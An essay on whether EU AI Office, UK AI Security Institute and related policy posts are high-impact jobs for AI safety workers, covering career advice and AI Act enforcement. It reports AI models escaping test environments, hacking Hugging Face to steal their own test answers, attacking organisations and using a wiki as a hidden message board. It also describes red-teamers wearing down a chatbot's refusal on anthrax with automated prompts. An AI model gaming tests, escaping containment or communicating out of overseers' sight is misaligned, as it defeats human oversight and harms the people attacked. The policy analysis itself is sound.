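# Are European government jobs a high-impact choice for people working on AI safety?

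## What makes a government job high-impact, and which European jobs are in question?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, either through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models, nearly all of them American or Chinese. People who want to reduce the risks can work for those companies, for nonprofits or for governments. In Europe, the main government options are two young organisations, the AI Office of the European Commission (the EU's executive) in Brussels and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. There are also policy jobs in ministries and parliaments.

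### Why safety-minded people look to governments

Commission guidance names four "systemic risks" from the most capable models: helping someone carry out a biological attack, escaping human control, mounting cyberattacks, and manipulating people on a large scale (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, 2026). Loss of control and a cyberattack both happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the hidden answers to their own test.

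The usual argument for working in government is that a government can put the same duty on every company, whereas a company that slows down on its own to make its model safer may lose ground to one that doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a version of this argument as the reason for joining the British institute, writing in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and under-resourced. Another argument is that government is independent of the companies. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former prime minister Rishi Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

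Governments need knowledge to use their authority, though, and they are short of it. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog. One competent person might matter a lot in an institution that has power but too few people who understand the technology. But such an institution may move too slowly for anyone inside it to matter.

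### Posts in the AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the EU AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act calls a model that can do many different tasks a general-purpose AI model, and it puts extra duties on the companies that make the most capable ones. The office can fine those companies, demand information from them and test their models.

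The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, of which the two that matter here are AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance. The other four have briefs such as robotics, innovation policy, health, and "AI for Societal Good". In EU Careers' *Helen, European Commission*, a deputy head of unit describes her job developing AI tools for the public benefit, which is decent work but has little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. In July 2026, The Next Web counted 36 people on the team that evaluates frontier models.

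The European Commission's recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is the best public guide to the daily work and describes four kinds of job.

- Technology specialists build and run tests of what models can do and how dangerous they might be. They also join lawyers on case teams that investigate possible breaches of the Act.
- Legal officers work on those cases too, and help to write guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation.
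- Operations specialists keep track of each company under supervision. They sort the incoming correspondence, chase missed deadlines and write briefings.
- Paralegals manage case files and gather and sort evidence.

On 24 August 2026, for example, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the weeks around that date, someone had to decide what to ask, make sure the questions had a firm legal basis, and notice what was missing from the answers. This work looks routine from day to day, but a badly chosen question gets a useless answer, and the company will not volunteer a better one.

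About 40 posts are expected under the call during 2027, if the budget allows. All are for contract agents, who are EU employees without the tenure of a permanent official. They are hired for one year at first and can stay for at most six. A vacancy notice for the regulation and compliance unit instead offered a temporary agent contract, at grades from AD5, for graduate entry, to AD12, for senior staff (European Commission, 2025).

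### Posts in the AI Security Institute

The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body with no regulatory power. It mainly tests frontier models before and after their release and reports its findings to the British and allied governments. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year (AI Security Institute, *About*), and in October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It cannot compel them to, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) centres its critique on this weakness.

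The Star's report describes a team of researchers at work on one day in May 2026. Four of them were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. The team then shares what it finds with the company.

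Other researchers do slower work. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* lists sample projects such as building a benchmark for how well an outsider can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and reproducing known kinds of misbehaviour in models that anyone can download.

Researchers work with people whose jobs don't involve writing code. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a programme manager who turns "we should probably look into X" into a plan with milestones, identifies what is delaying the work, and deals with government partners who want to know what the results mean. Policy staff present the findings to ministers and officials, whose decisions may change as a result.

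### Policy officials, parliaments and national ministries

The British posts outside the institute have just moved. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce close to the prime minister, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objects that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments and that such reorganisations take up officials' time.

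Such an official deals with letters like the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), sent on 4 September by the chair of a select committee to the AI minister. The chair asks what the Hugging Face incident means for British policy, and whether companies' voluntary commitments are still enough or the government is considering new legal requirements. The minister had two weeks to answer. Civil servants draft replies like that one, mostly by restating settled policy, but occasionally there is none and the drafter has to propose one.

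A few people in No 10, the prime minister's office, work much closer to the decision. The prime minister has one AI adviser at a time. Jade Leung, who held the post until September 2026, helped shape the government's approach across national security, public services and growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Staff in the European Parliament work for the members who amend the AI Act and oversee the Commission, so they spend their time on amendments, briefings, letters and written questions rather than enforcement. In May 2026, five members from different political groups wrote to the Commission to warn that the AI Office had too few people for its tasks. Other members have proposed rules on who pays when AI causes damage (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National ministries have their own input through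 the AI Board, where a representative of each member state advises on how to apply the Act. Ministry officials prepare that representative's position.

### A formula for impact

The word "impact" in this debate comes largely from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* breaks the question into role impact (the opportunity the post gives), career capital, personal fit and supportive conditions such as decent hours. In the standard version, as the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, explains, one adds up the other factors and multiplies the total by personal fit. For government posts it helps to open up "role impact", leave job satisfaction aside and put possible harm in:

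Impact = V × (p − q) + C − H

V is how much safer the world would be if the decisions someone in the post can influence came out well instead of badly. A rule that binds every frontier company has a much larger V than the wording of a leaflet.

The next term, p, is the chance that this person, once in the post, changes a decision from the worse outcome to the better one. It is low for almost any official, because many people influence each government decision.

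Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened had someone else, or no one, held the job. Here it is p minus q, where q is the chance that the next-best hire would have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist has a 3% chance of getting a serious flaw fixed in how the Commission tests models, and the runner-up for the post would have had a 2% chance. The specialist's counterfactual impact is then one percentage point. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, it is three percentage points.

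So it matters whether these employers can find people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports trouble with recruitment, which lowers q. But it also reports some strong technical hires in the safety unit, which raises q for the posts a safety researcher would want. The formula also leaves out any good the runner-up might do elsewhere.

Personal fit, a person's chance of excelling in the job, is not a separate variable because it affects p and C. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone twice as good at a job has roughly twice the impact. The effect is larger when impact is measured relative to the next-best candidate. Doubling the specialist's 3% to 6% raises their lead over that candidate from one percentage point to four. This is a strong reason to prefer a job one would be unusually good at over a grander one where one would be about as good as the next-best candidate.

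C stands for career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and credentials that make a person more effective in later jobs. 80,000 Hours also counts savings, since someone with a year's expenses in the bank can afford to change course. It generally advises giving career capital more weight than immediate impact early in a career, and less later.

The value of C depends on timelines, estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most important work. Someone who expects that within three years has little time to use what a first job teaches and should judge the post mainly on V × (p − q), while someone who expects it in twenty years can treat the same post as training. Two sensible people with identical CVs can therefore disagree about whether to take the same job.

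Finally, H is the expected harm. An official can do damage by designing a test that gives false reassurance, or by handling a company so clumsily that it stops cooperating. Careers carry risk too. 80,000 Hours is fairly relaxed about long shots in general, but it advises caution over anything that could permanently ruin a reputation.

The formula is for comparing options and noticing which term an argument has left out. It can't give a precise result, because nobody has units for these quantities. Enthusiasts tend to talk about V and forget q. Sceptics often point to a small p, but even a small chance of changing a very large decision has some value.

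### Why the answer differs from person to person

Nationality limits which of these jobs a person can apply for. The Commission's contract posts are open only to EU citizens with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second, which excludes British citizens who don't also hold an EU citizenship. AISI's technical posts are more open. AI Security Institute's *Careers* offers visa sponsorship for almost all nationalities, and the leader of the red team that The Star visited is American. AISI's non-technical posts follow civil service rules and require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. An Indian policy analyst could therefore apply to AISI but not to the Commission, while a German analyst who has never lived in Britain could apply only to the Commission. A Maltese or Cypriot analyst could apply to both, as a citizen of both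 the EU and the Commonwealth. Security vetting for many British posts also requires prior residence in the UK, from about two years to more than ten, depending on the level.

Skills change both p and q. The Commission wants its technology specialists to know subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or AI hardware. People who do can usually find work at a company, so the runner-up may be much weaker. A generalist probably competes with more candidates who are nearly as good. Legal officers need a master's degree and at least two years' relevant experience, which rules out new graduates.

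Seniority raises both V and p because a head of unit, unlike a paralegal, can decide which company to look at next. It also raises q, because senior posts attract people who are already good.

### Why influence on policy is hard to measure

No one can observe p directly, because no one can see how the same decision would have gone with a different person in the job, and the outcome that matters most is a disaster that doesn't happen. Case teams mix lawyers, engineers and policy staff, which makes one person's contribution hard to isolate, and a minister who changes course rarely explains which memo was responsible. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, so some of its most consequential work may leave no public trace.

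The remaining evidence is largely testimony from people with a stake in the answer. In *Reflections on AISI*, written on leaving the institute, Irving credits it with having done "a tremendous amount" to sharpen the conversation about AI risk within government. Irving was well placed to know, but was also one of the institute's leaders, and a sharper conversation does not in itself make models safer. The institute also promises "direct influence on how frontier AI is governed" on its careers page, which is meant to attract applicants.

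The red team's reports to companies are better evidence because one can follow the steps. The researchers break a safeguard and tell the company, which, according to the team leader, tries to fix it and reports back. But an outsider still cannot tell whether the company's own testers would have found the same flaw soon afterwards.

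## What have career advisers said about these jobs?

Nobody can directly measure how much these jobs achieve, so people deciding whether to apply rely heavily on advice, and there isn't much of it. 80,000 Hours has written at length about AI policy careers, but mostly about American ones. Nearly all the advice on Brussels is in EA Forum posts, some of them anonymous.

### 80,000 Hours on AI policy

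The strongest endorsement is in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024). In August 2024 the organisation moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of high-impact careers, and technical research on AI safety down to second. Its nine reasons included that governments looked readier to act than a few years earlier, that the number of jobs was growing fast, and that people with strong technical records were choosing policy because they expected to achieve more there. It also argued that even a breakthrough in safety research would probably need rules to make companies apply it consistently.

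80,000 Hours was assessing the whole field of AI governance, which includes think tanks and the policy teams of AI companies. One of its nine reasons was that jobs inside those companies can be critical. A reader could agree with the whole assessment and still think a job in Brussels is a poor choice. 80,000 Hours also expected safety research to remain the best option for many people who are good at it. In mid-2026 AI governance still came first in the careers menu on its website, though the menu is not a ranking.

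The advice on government jobs centres on Washington. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023), 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to matter most for the foreseeable future, because it has jurisdiction over the leading companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. The article covered the UK, the EU and China in one sentence, saying that all three might offer opportunities too. A current 80,000 Hours review, *AI policy in the US government*, repeats the judgement about Washington. In November 2025, the organisation published *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to the specific institutions where it thinks people can do most. It seems to have published nothing similar for London or Brussels.

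The government employers named in 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* and *AI policy and strategy research* are all American, even where European ones would fit. *Technical governance* describes a severe shortage of people with quantitative skills in policy work, which could also describe the AI Office's hiring problem. *AI policy and strategy research* lists three government employers, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the US government. It doesn't list AISI, which does much the same for the British government.

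This looks like a lack of research rather than a low opinion of these jobs. An April 2026 list of resources from 80,000 Hours, *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, includes a remark that the equivalents of American government jobs in other countries "can also be highly impactful", but it gives no argument, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The preference for Washington is also little help to most Europeans, because most US federal jobs require American citizenship.

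One piece of the American advice partly applies in Europe. 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a junior civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time, but it makes an exception for people with a lot of relevant outside experience. The objection applies well to a graduate who joins a British ministry hoping to move to AI later, but less to a machine learning engineer whom AISI or the AI Office hires directly into the relevant team.

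### An old review of the British civil service

The one European exception is 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a review of the UK civil service. 80,000 Hours' *New career review* (2017) announced it in October 2017, six years before the government founded AISI. The reviewers spoke to eight civil servants, three at the Treasury and five on the Fast Stream, a graduate training scheme. They also interviewed a senior political adviser, an experienced official who had moved to a think tank, and the development economist Owen Barder, and they read several books on how British government works. They call this a medium-depth investigation. None of the interviewees seems to have worked on AI.

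The argument was that officials settle many of the details because ministers have no time to supervise everything. One interviewee at the Treasury had in effect decided where £250 million went, because ministers were looking only at larger sums. Total government spending came to £157 million a year for each senior civil servant. The reviewers guessed that a talented official could make a budget 1–10% more effective, and admitted that this came from rough impressions.

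They concluded that the civil service can be among the best options for someone who has a good chance of getting an influential role, can work on one of the world's most pressing problems, and has a clear edge over a typical official. These conditions are close to the formula above, with the edge corresponding to p − q. They have held up better than the numbers, which have little bearing on AI. AISI's influence comes from the tests it designs and from what companies and ministers do with the results, so spending per official is a poor guide to its influence.

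Some of the practical advice is out of date. For AI, the reviewers suggested the Government Office for Science and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which one interviewee expected to make much of future AI policy. Responsibility for AI has since moved twice and is now largely with the Cabinet Office, which the reviewers recommended for its work on national security and catastrophes. They also told people who are much better at research than at dealing with colleagues to try academia or a think tank. That made sense in 2017, before the British government had a laboratory for testing frontier models.

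The reviewers also advised against specialist analytical jobs, because generalists tend to decide the main parts of a policy while specialists supply particular analyses. This warning may still apply. AISI's researchers have far more control over their own work than a departmental statistician did, but generalists elsewhere in government decide what to do about their results.

80,000 Hours still publishes the review, and its job board links to it. The board's *UK Government* page lists ten open roles, in a category that also covers animal welfare and climate change. A separate page, *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, lists six at AISI. A listing presumably means that someone at 80,000 Hours thought the job worth considering, which is a weak endorsement. The AISI page describes the institute's mission and links to general articles about AI risk and policy, but doesn't assess what its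 staff achieve.

For Brussels, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from the careers advisers 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, advertises a mid-career programme run by the Talos Network. The programme pays €5,000 a month and offers mentoring and placements in European AI policy. It can bring people closer to a government job but isn't one itself.

### The EA Forum debate about Brussels

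The earliest guide still in circulation is Langosco's, from 2019. It is one of two guides that BlueDot Impact's *European AI policy careers* refers readers to. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety, and its staff say on the same page that they do not yet have expertise in European policy careers. Langosco had no personal experience of the field either, and based the guide on conversations with people in the EU institutions and national governments, using an American guide from 80,000 Hours as a model.

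Langosco tentatively favoured starting in a national government. Moving from there to Brussels is easier than moving back, and several interviewees warned that a Commission official might spend years on fisheries before working on anything related to AI. But Langosco also heard that just two or three fairly junior officers may draft a piece of EU legislation.

The other guide, *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, appeared in 2020. Its anonymous author had been thinking about such a career for about a year, had attended a workshop and had talked to people in the field. The author ranked American national security policy above European foreign policy and British technology policy and, less firmly, above EU regulation of AI. The author doubted the EU option partly because the EU was about to pass a law on AI and later decisions were expected to matter less, with the next major law perhaps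 10 to 20 years away.

That forecast proved inaccurate. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. General-purpose models entered the negotiations later, and the Code of Practice, with its detailed safety requirements for frontier companies, came out only in July 2025. So the opportunity lasted at least five years, and much of the regulation that matters for frontier AI came late in that period. The author treated the law's passage as the decisive moment, but a great deal depended on the code that followed and on the officials who apply it.

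In early 2022, another contributor compiled a list of arguments for and against working in Brussels. The first argument in favor was the worldwide reach of EU rules, and the first against was the EU's weakness in building AI. The contributor disagreed with some of the arguments but concluded that, on balance, the EU was relevant, and ended by inviting readers to apply for an EU policy job at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

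The list also included an estimate that about five full-time people from the effective altruism movement were working on EU AI governance. The compiler thought a sixth person might be unusually valuable, but would have few colleagues and little funding with which to build a career. Aird's *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022) summarizes the case for the EU, but Aird thought that people in AI governance were probably giving it enough attention already. Aird also warned that the post was written quickly and outside Aird's own area.

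Advisers' views had changed by February 2024, when the AI Act had nearly passed. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* (2024), whose anonymous author claimed long experience in the field, called the new AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact". It advised readers to join at once, because early choices in a new organisation tend to last. The guide also covered national regulators, think tanks, the private offices of commissioners, and the Dutch officials who control exports of chipmaking machines, but it recommended none of these as firmly.

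This advice has held up fairly well. The author expected the office to employ 100 people, and it has since grown beyond that. Someone who followed the advice would have been at the office while the Commission was drawing up the Code of Practice. They would also have had to wait until August 2026 for the office's enforcement powers to begin, a long time for anyone who took the job to investigate companies.

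### The 2026 appeal from Commission staff

In February 2026 a few current and former Commission staff published *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (EAs are effective altruists). It is the most useful of the forum posts, partly because they concede that most jobs in the Commission are "fairly low impact". They say a few jobs, however, give an official near-exclusive control over whole chapters of a legislative proposal or over tens of millions of euros a year. Officials also have discretion over technical matters, such as the kinds of evaluation that frontier AI companies must run.

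In their experience, how good a job is depends mainly on the unit and surprisingly little on seniority. Outsiders find it hard to tell which units are influential, and the first one a person joins tends to shape where they go next. Replying to a comment, *EU policy careers*, the account behind the appeal, said that impact easily differs a hundredfold between policy topics, even within the same broad problem. If this guess is even roughly right, the average value of a Commission job is almost useless for judging a particular one.

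The odds of getting in are also low. The authors timed the appeal to a competition for permanent entry-level posts, the first for generalists since 2019. On their figures, if about 25,000 people applied, as in 2019, some 5% would reach the reserve list and about a third of those would get a job. That is less than 2% overall, and those hired would not necessarily join a unit that deals with frontier AI. The authors expected more candidates than in 2019, so the real figure is probably lower. One reader with experience of EU careers commented that the AI Office's contract posts were an exception because they were clearly defined jobs, and that most people might have reasonable alternatives to the rest.

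The weakest part of the appeal is its treatment of counterfactual impact. The authors argue that the impact of a government job is often "entirely counterfactual", because whoever would otherwise get it would have very different values and no habit of comparing the scale of problems. Another reader, apparently a Commission veteran, objected that the health and environment departments have had similar idealists for decades. A more basic problem is that if any competent engineer would spot the flaw in a test, hiring the one who cares more about catastrophe makes no difference. The argument works best for choices where competent people would disagree about what to look at first.

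Officials also can't simply act on their own values. *Ideological tensions between effective altruism and the UK civil service*, a 2022 post by a British official working on law and AI, describes the usual division of labour: civil servants recommend a decision and the minister has the final say. 80,000 Hours tells British readers that, as civil servants, they will have to carry out decisions they disagree with.

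According to a guess in the appeal, about two dozen effective altruists work in the EU institutions across all subjects, with only one or two in most fields. This isn't comparable with the 2022 figure of five people, which covered only AI and wasn't limited to the institutions. Someone who has organised effective altruist gatherings in Brussels since 2016 commented that nearly nobody there worked on EU policy in the early years, but policy people now seem to make up about half.

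The 2022 argument that a newcomer would be almost alone should be judged by how many people work on AI safety, not by how many belong to a movement. Dozens work on it in the AI Office's safety unit, so the argument no longer applies there. It may still apply to a particular skill that the unit lacks.

### How much weight the advice can bear

These guides agree partly because they share sources. Langosco adapted 80,000 Hours' work. The 2020 author referred readers to Langosco for EU details and to 80,000 Hours for advice on personal fit, and BlueDot then recommended both guides. All four documents call Brussels promising, but they may reflect the opinions of a fairly small group of people.

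Many of the advisers also have a stake in what they recommend. The Commission staff are defending a choice they made, and the person who compiled the 2022 advice was promoting a vacancy. People who left Brussels in frustration have less reason to write a guide, although former staff did help write the appeal. Anonymity makes these interests harder to judge. The advisers who wrote anonymously in 2020 and 2024 feared that discussing career strategy openly would hurt their reputations, which is understandable, but readers can't check what they had done.

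In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy towards AI, which it described as a bet that might fail. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds other work on AI risk, as 80,000 Hours discloses. It is therefore no longer neutral on whether people should work on AI at all, though none of this biases it towards Brussels, which it has mostly ignored. A reader commenting on the forum announcement *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* attacked its long-standing practice of steering people into influential positions as a high-risk strategy. The complaint was about jobs at AI companies, but it is also relevant to government jobs, since influence is only worth having if the person uses it well.

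The most serious gap is that no author reports what happened to the people who took the advice, not even the one who wrote in 2024 after advising dozens. It would help a lot to know how many applied, how many got in, which units they joined, and whether they were still there two years later. Without that information, nobody can tell whether people who followed the guides got one of the few influential jobs or one of the many others.

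The Treasury official of 2017, Langosco's interviewees in 2019 and the Commission staff of 2026 all describe fairly junior officials making important decisions. These accounts are probably independent of each other, but they are selected examples, and 80,000 Hours found that many British civil servants don't feel they have much influence. Still, the accounts suggest that p can be well above zero for someone in the right job, even without a senior title.

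The advisers disagree about how much seniority matters. 80,000 Hours thinks senior civil servants have much more influence than junior ones, and advises newcomers not to start at the bottom. The Commission staff think the unit matters far more than the grade. Both could be right about the institutions they know, because political appointees hold many of the most influential jobs in Washington, while career officials do much of the drafting at the Commission. The Commission staff are the better guide to Brussels, and they strongly recommend talking to people inside the Commission before choosing a unit.

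## What can EU officials make AI companies do?

Whether the AI Office is one of the few influential places to work in Brussels depends on what it can make companies do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to question companies, test their models, fine them, order changes to a model, or take a model off the European market. By early December it had publicly done no more than ask questions.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

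The duties took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. Since August 2025, any company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how it built the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is capable enough to count as posing systemic risk, the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Companies replace their best models so often that this limits the effect of the exception.

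The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, describes it as a voluntary code that outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote and the Commission has endorsed. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for companies whose models pose systemic risk. They promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, protect it from theft, and send the AI Office a report on why they think it is safe enough to release.

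Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta is the best-known company that refused. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties, but it has to find its own way to show that it complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Commission guidelines under which signatories get more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

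The code is useful to officials because it contains promises that someone can check. A duty to reduce systemic risk could mean almost anything, but whether a company properly ran a particular test it had promised is a question of fact. However, the evidence comes mostly from the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three nonprofits made this complaint. They want the EU to be able to verify for itself what companies report about their computing power and test results.

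### Documents, tests, orders and fines

An investigation will normally start with a request for information. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from any company that makes a general-purpose model. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline (summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*). If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company for ignoring that one (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A false or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

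If the answers leave doubts, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also trigger a test. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The EU has strong rules on access to AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that runs it. They can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do, because a company that saw the test questions could prepare the model for them.

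The Commission has to specify in its decision exactly what access it wants, and it can set minimum speeds. So someone in the office has to know what to ask for, as with written questions.

Outside experts can do part of the work, but the Commission has to check that they are independent, including by reviewing their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. People tend to learn how to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them, so this check, though sensible, may shrink a pool of experts that Christoph already considers very small.

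When the European Commission finds a problem, it can use *Article 93* to require a company to meet its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle in the same way. Many AI cases will probably end this way too, since settling spares both sides years in court.

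If the Commission sees initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers can see the evidence.

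### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, who represents AI companies, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

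OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some companies with which it was already in close contact, and Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that it was in close contact with both. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

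The Commission took a harder tone in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. When asked about the agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time it had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nothing suggests that the Commission had used Article 92 to get that access, and Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA an earlier Mythos model.

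The Commission sent requests to the two companies in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests around the 9th, the day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about losing control of models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

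On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

This is a fairly normal pace for the Commission. Christoph compares it to enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The same could happen with AI companies, although AI changes a lot in a year, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a case ends. A case about how a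 company contains its models during testing would stay relevant longer than one about a particular model.

### From an analyst's finding to a decision

Under *Article 88* of the Act, only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. The office isn't an independent regulator. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces a definition under which any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The law doesn't specify who signs what within the Commission, so the following example is partly a guess, based on the legal procedure and the office's job descriptions.

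Suppose a technology specialist in the safety unit is reading a company's account of how it keeps AI agents inside a test environment, and notices that the company checked the environment only with a much weaker model than the one it now tests there. Junior staff matter most at this point, because if the specialist misses the problem, nobody more senior is likely to read the document closely enough to find it.

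The specialist writes a note, and the head of unit decides what to do with it. The AI Office has said it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange between experts. The head of unit could choose that, send a formal request, or decide that another company is more urgent. If the note isn't convincing, the head of unit can drop the matter without any outsider knowing.

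Suppose the unit head chooses a formal request. A legal officer checks that it has a sound basis, and the specialist writes the technical questions. The company's reply is vague, so the case team proposes an evaluation. The specialist has to list the access the team needs, such as running the company's strongest model inside its own test environment. Someone more senior has to approve the decision. With a company of this size, Virkkunen or her private office would probably want to know first.

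Suppose a test shows that a model can escape its environment, and the company offers to rebuild that environment within three months. The specialist judges whether the rebuilt version would contain the model, the unit head and the lawyers negotiate the wording and the deadline, and the commissioner decides whether to accept the offer or seek a fine. The whole Commission would have to decide on a fine or a recall, and other commissioners, including the one responsible for trade with the United States, would want a say.

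In the formula, the specialist's p is highest at the first step and falls at each later one. A junior officer can't make the Commission fine anyone but can decide whether a case has solid evidence, and a commissioner can hardly act on a problem that nobody has found. The unit head may be best placed, knowing enough technical detail to understand the problem and having enough authority to choose which cases go forward.

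### Staff numbers

The published staff figures differ mostly because they cover different groups. The figure of more than 140 people is for the whole AI Office. The "over 40" that Agence Europe reported in June and the 36 that The Next Web counted in July almost certainly both refer to the safety unit. Nobody has explained the difference between those two figures, which might come from departures or from whether temporary staff are included.

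Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, which leaves about 30 to 35 people in regulation and compliance. The Commission plans to add roughly 40 posts to these two units in 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, about 110 people will supervise general-purpose models.

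The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030, according to Christoph. The comparable current figure is the 71, since the recommendation covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. By that standard the Commission has less than half the people it needs, and would still be about 50 short at the end of 2027. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, but the five members of the European Parliament who wrote to the Commission in May had a similar worry. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, has since added to the Commission's tasks.

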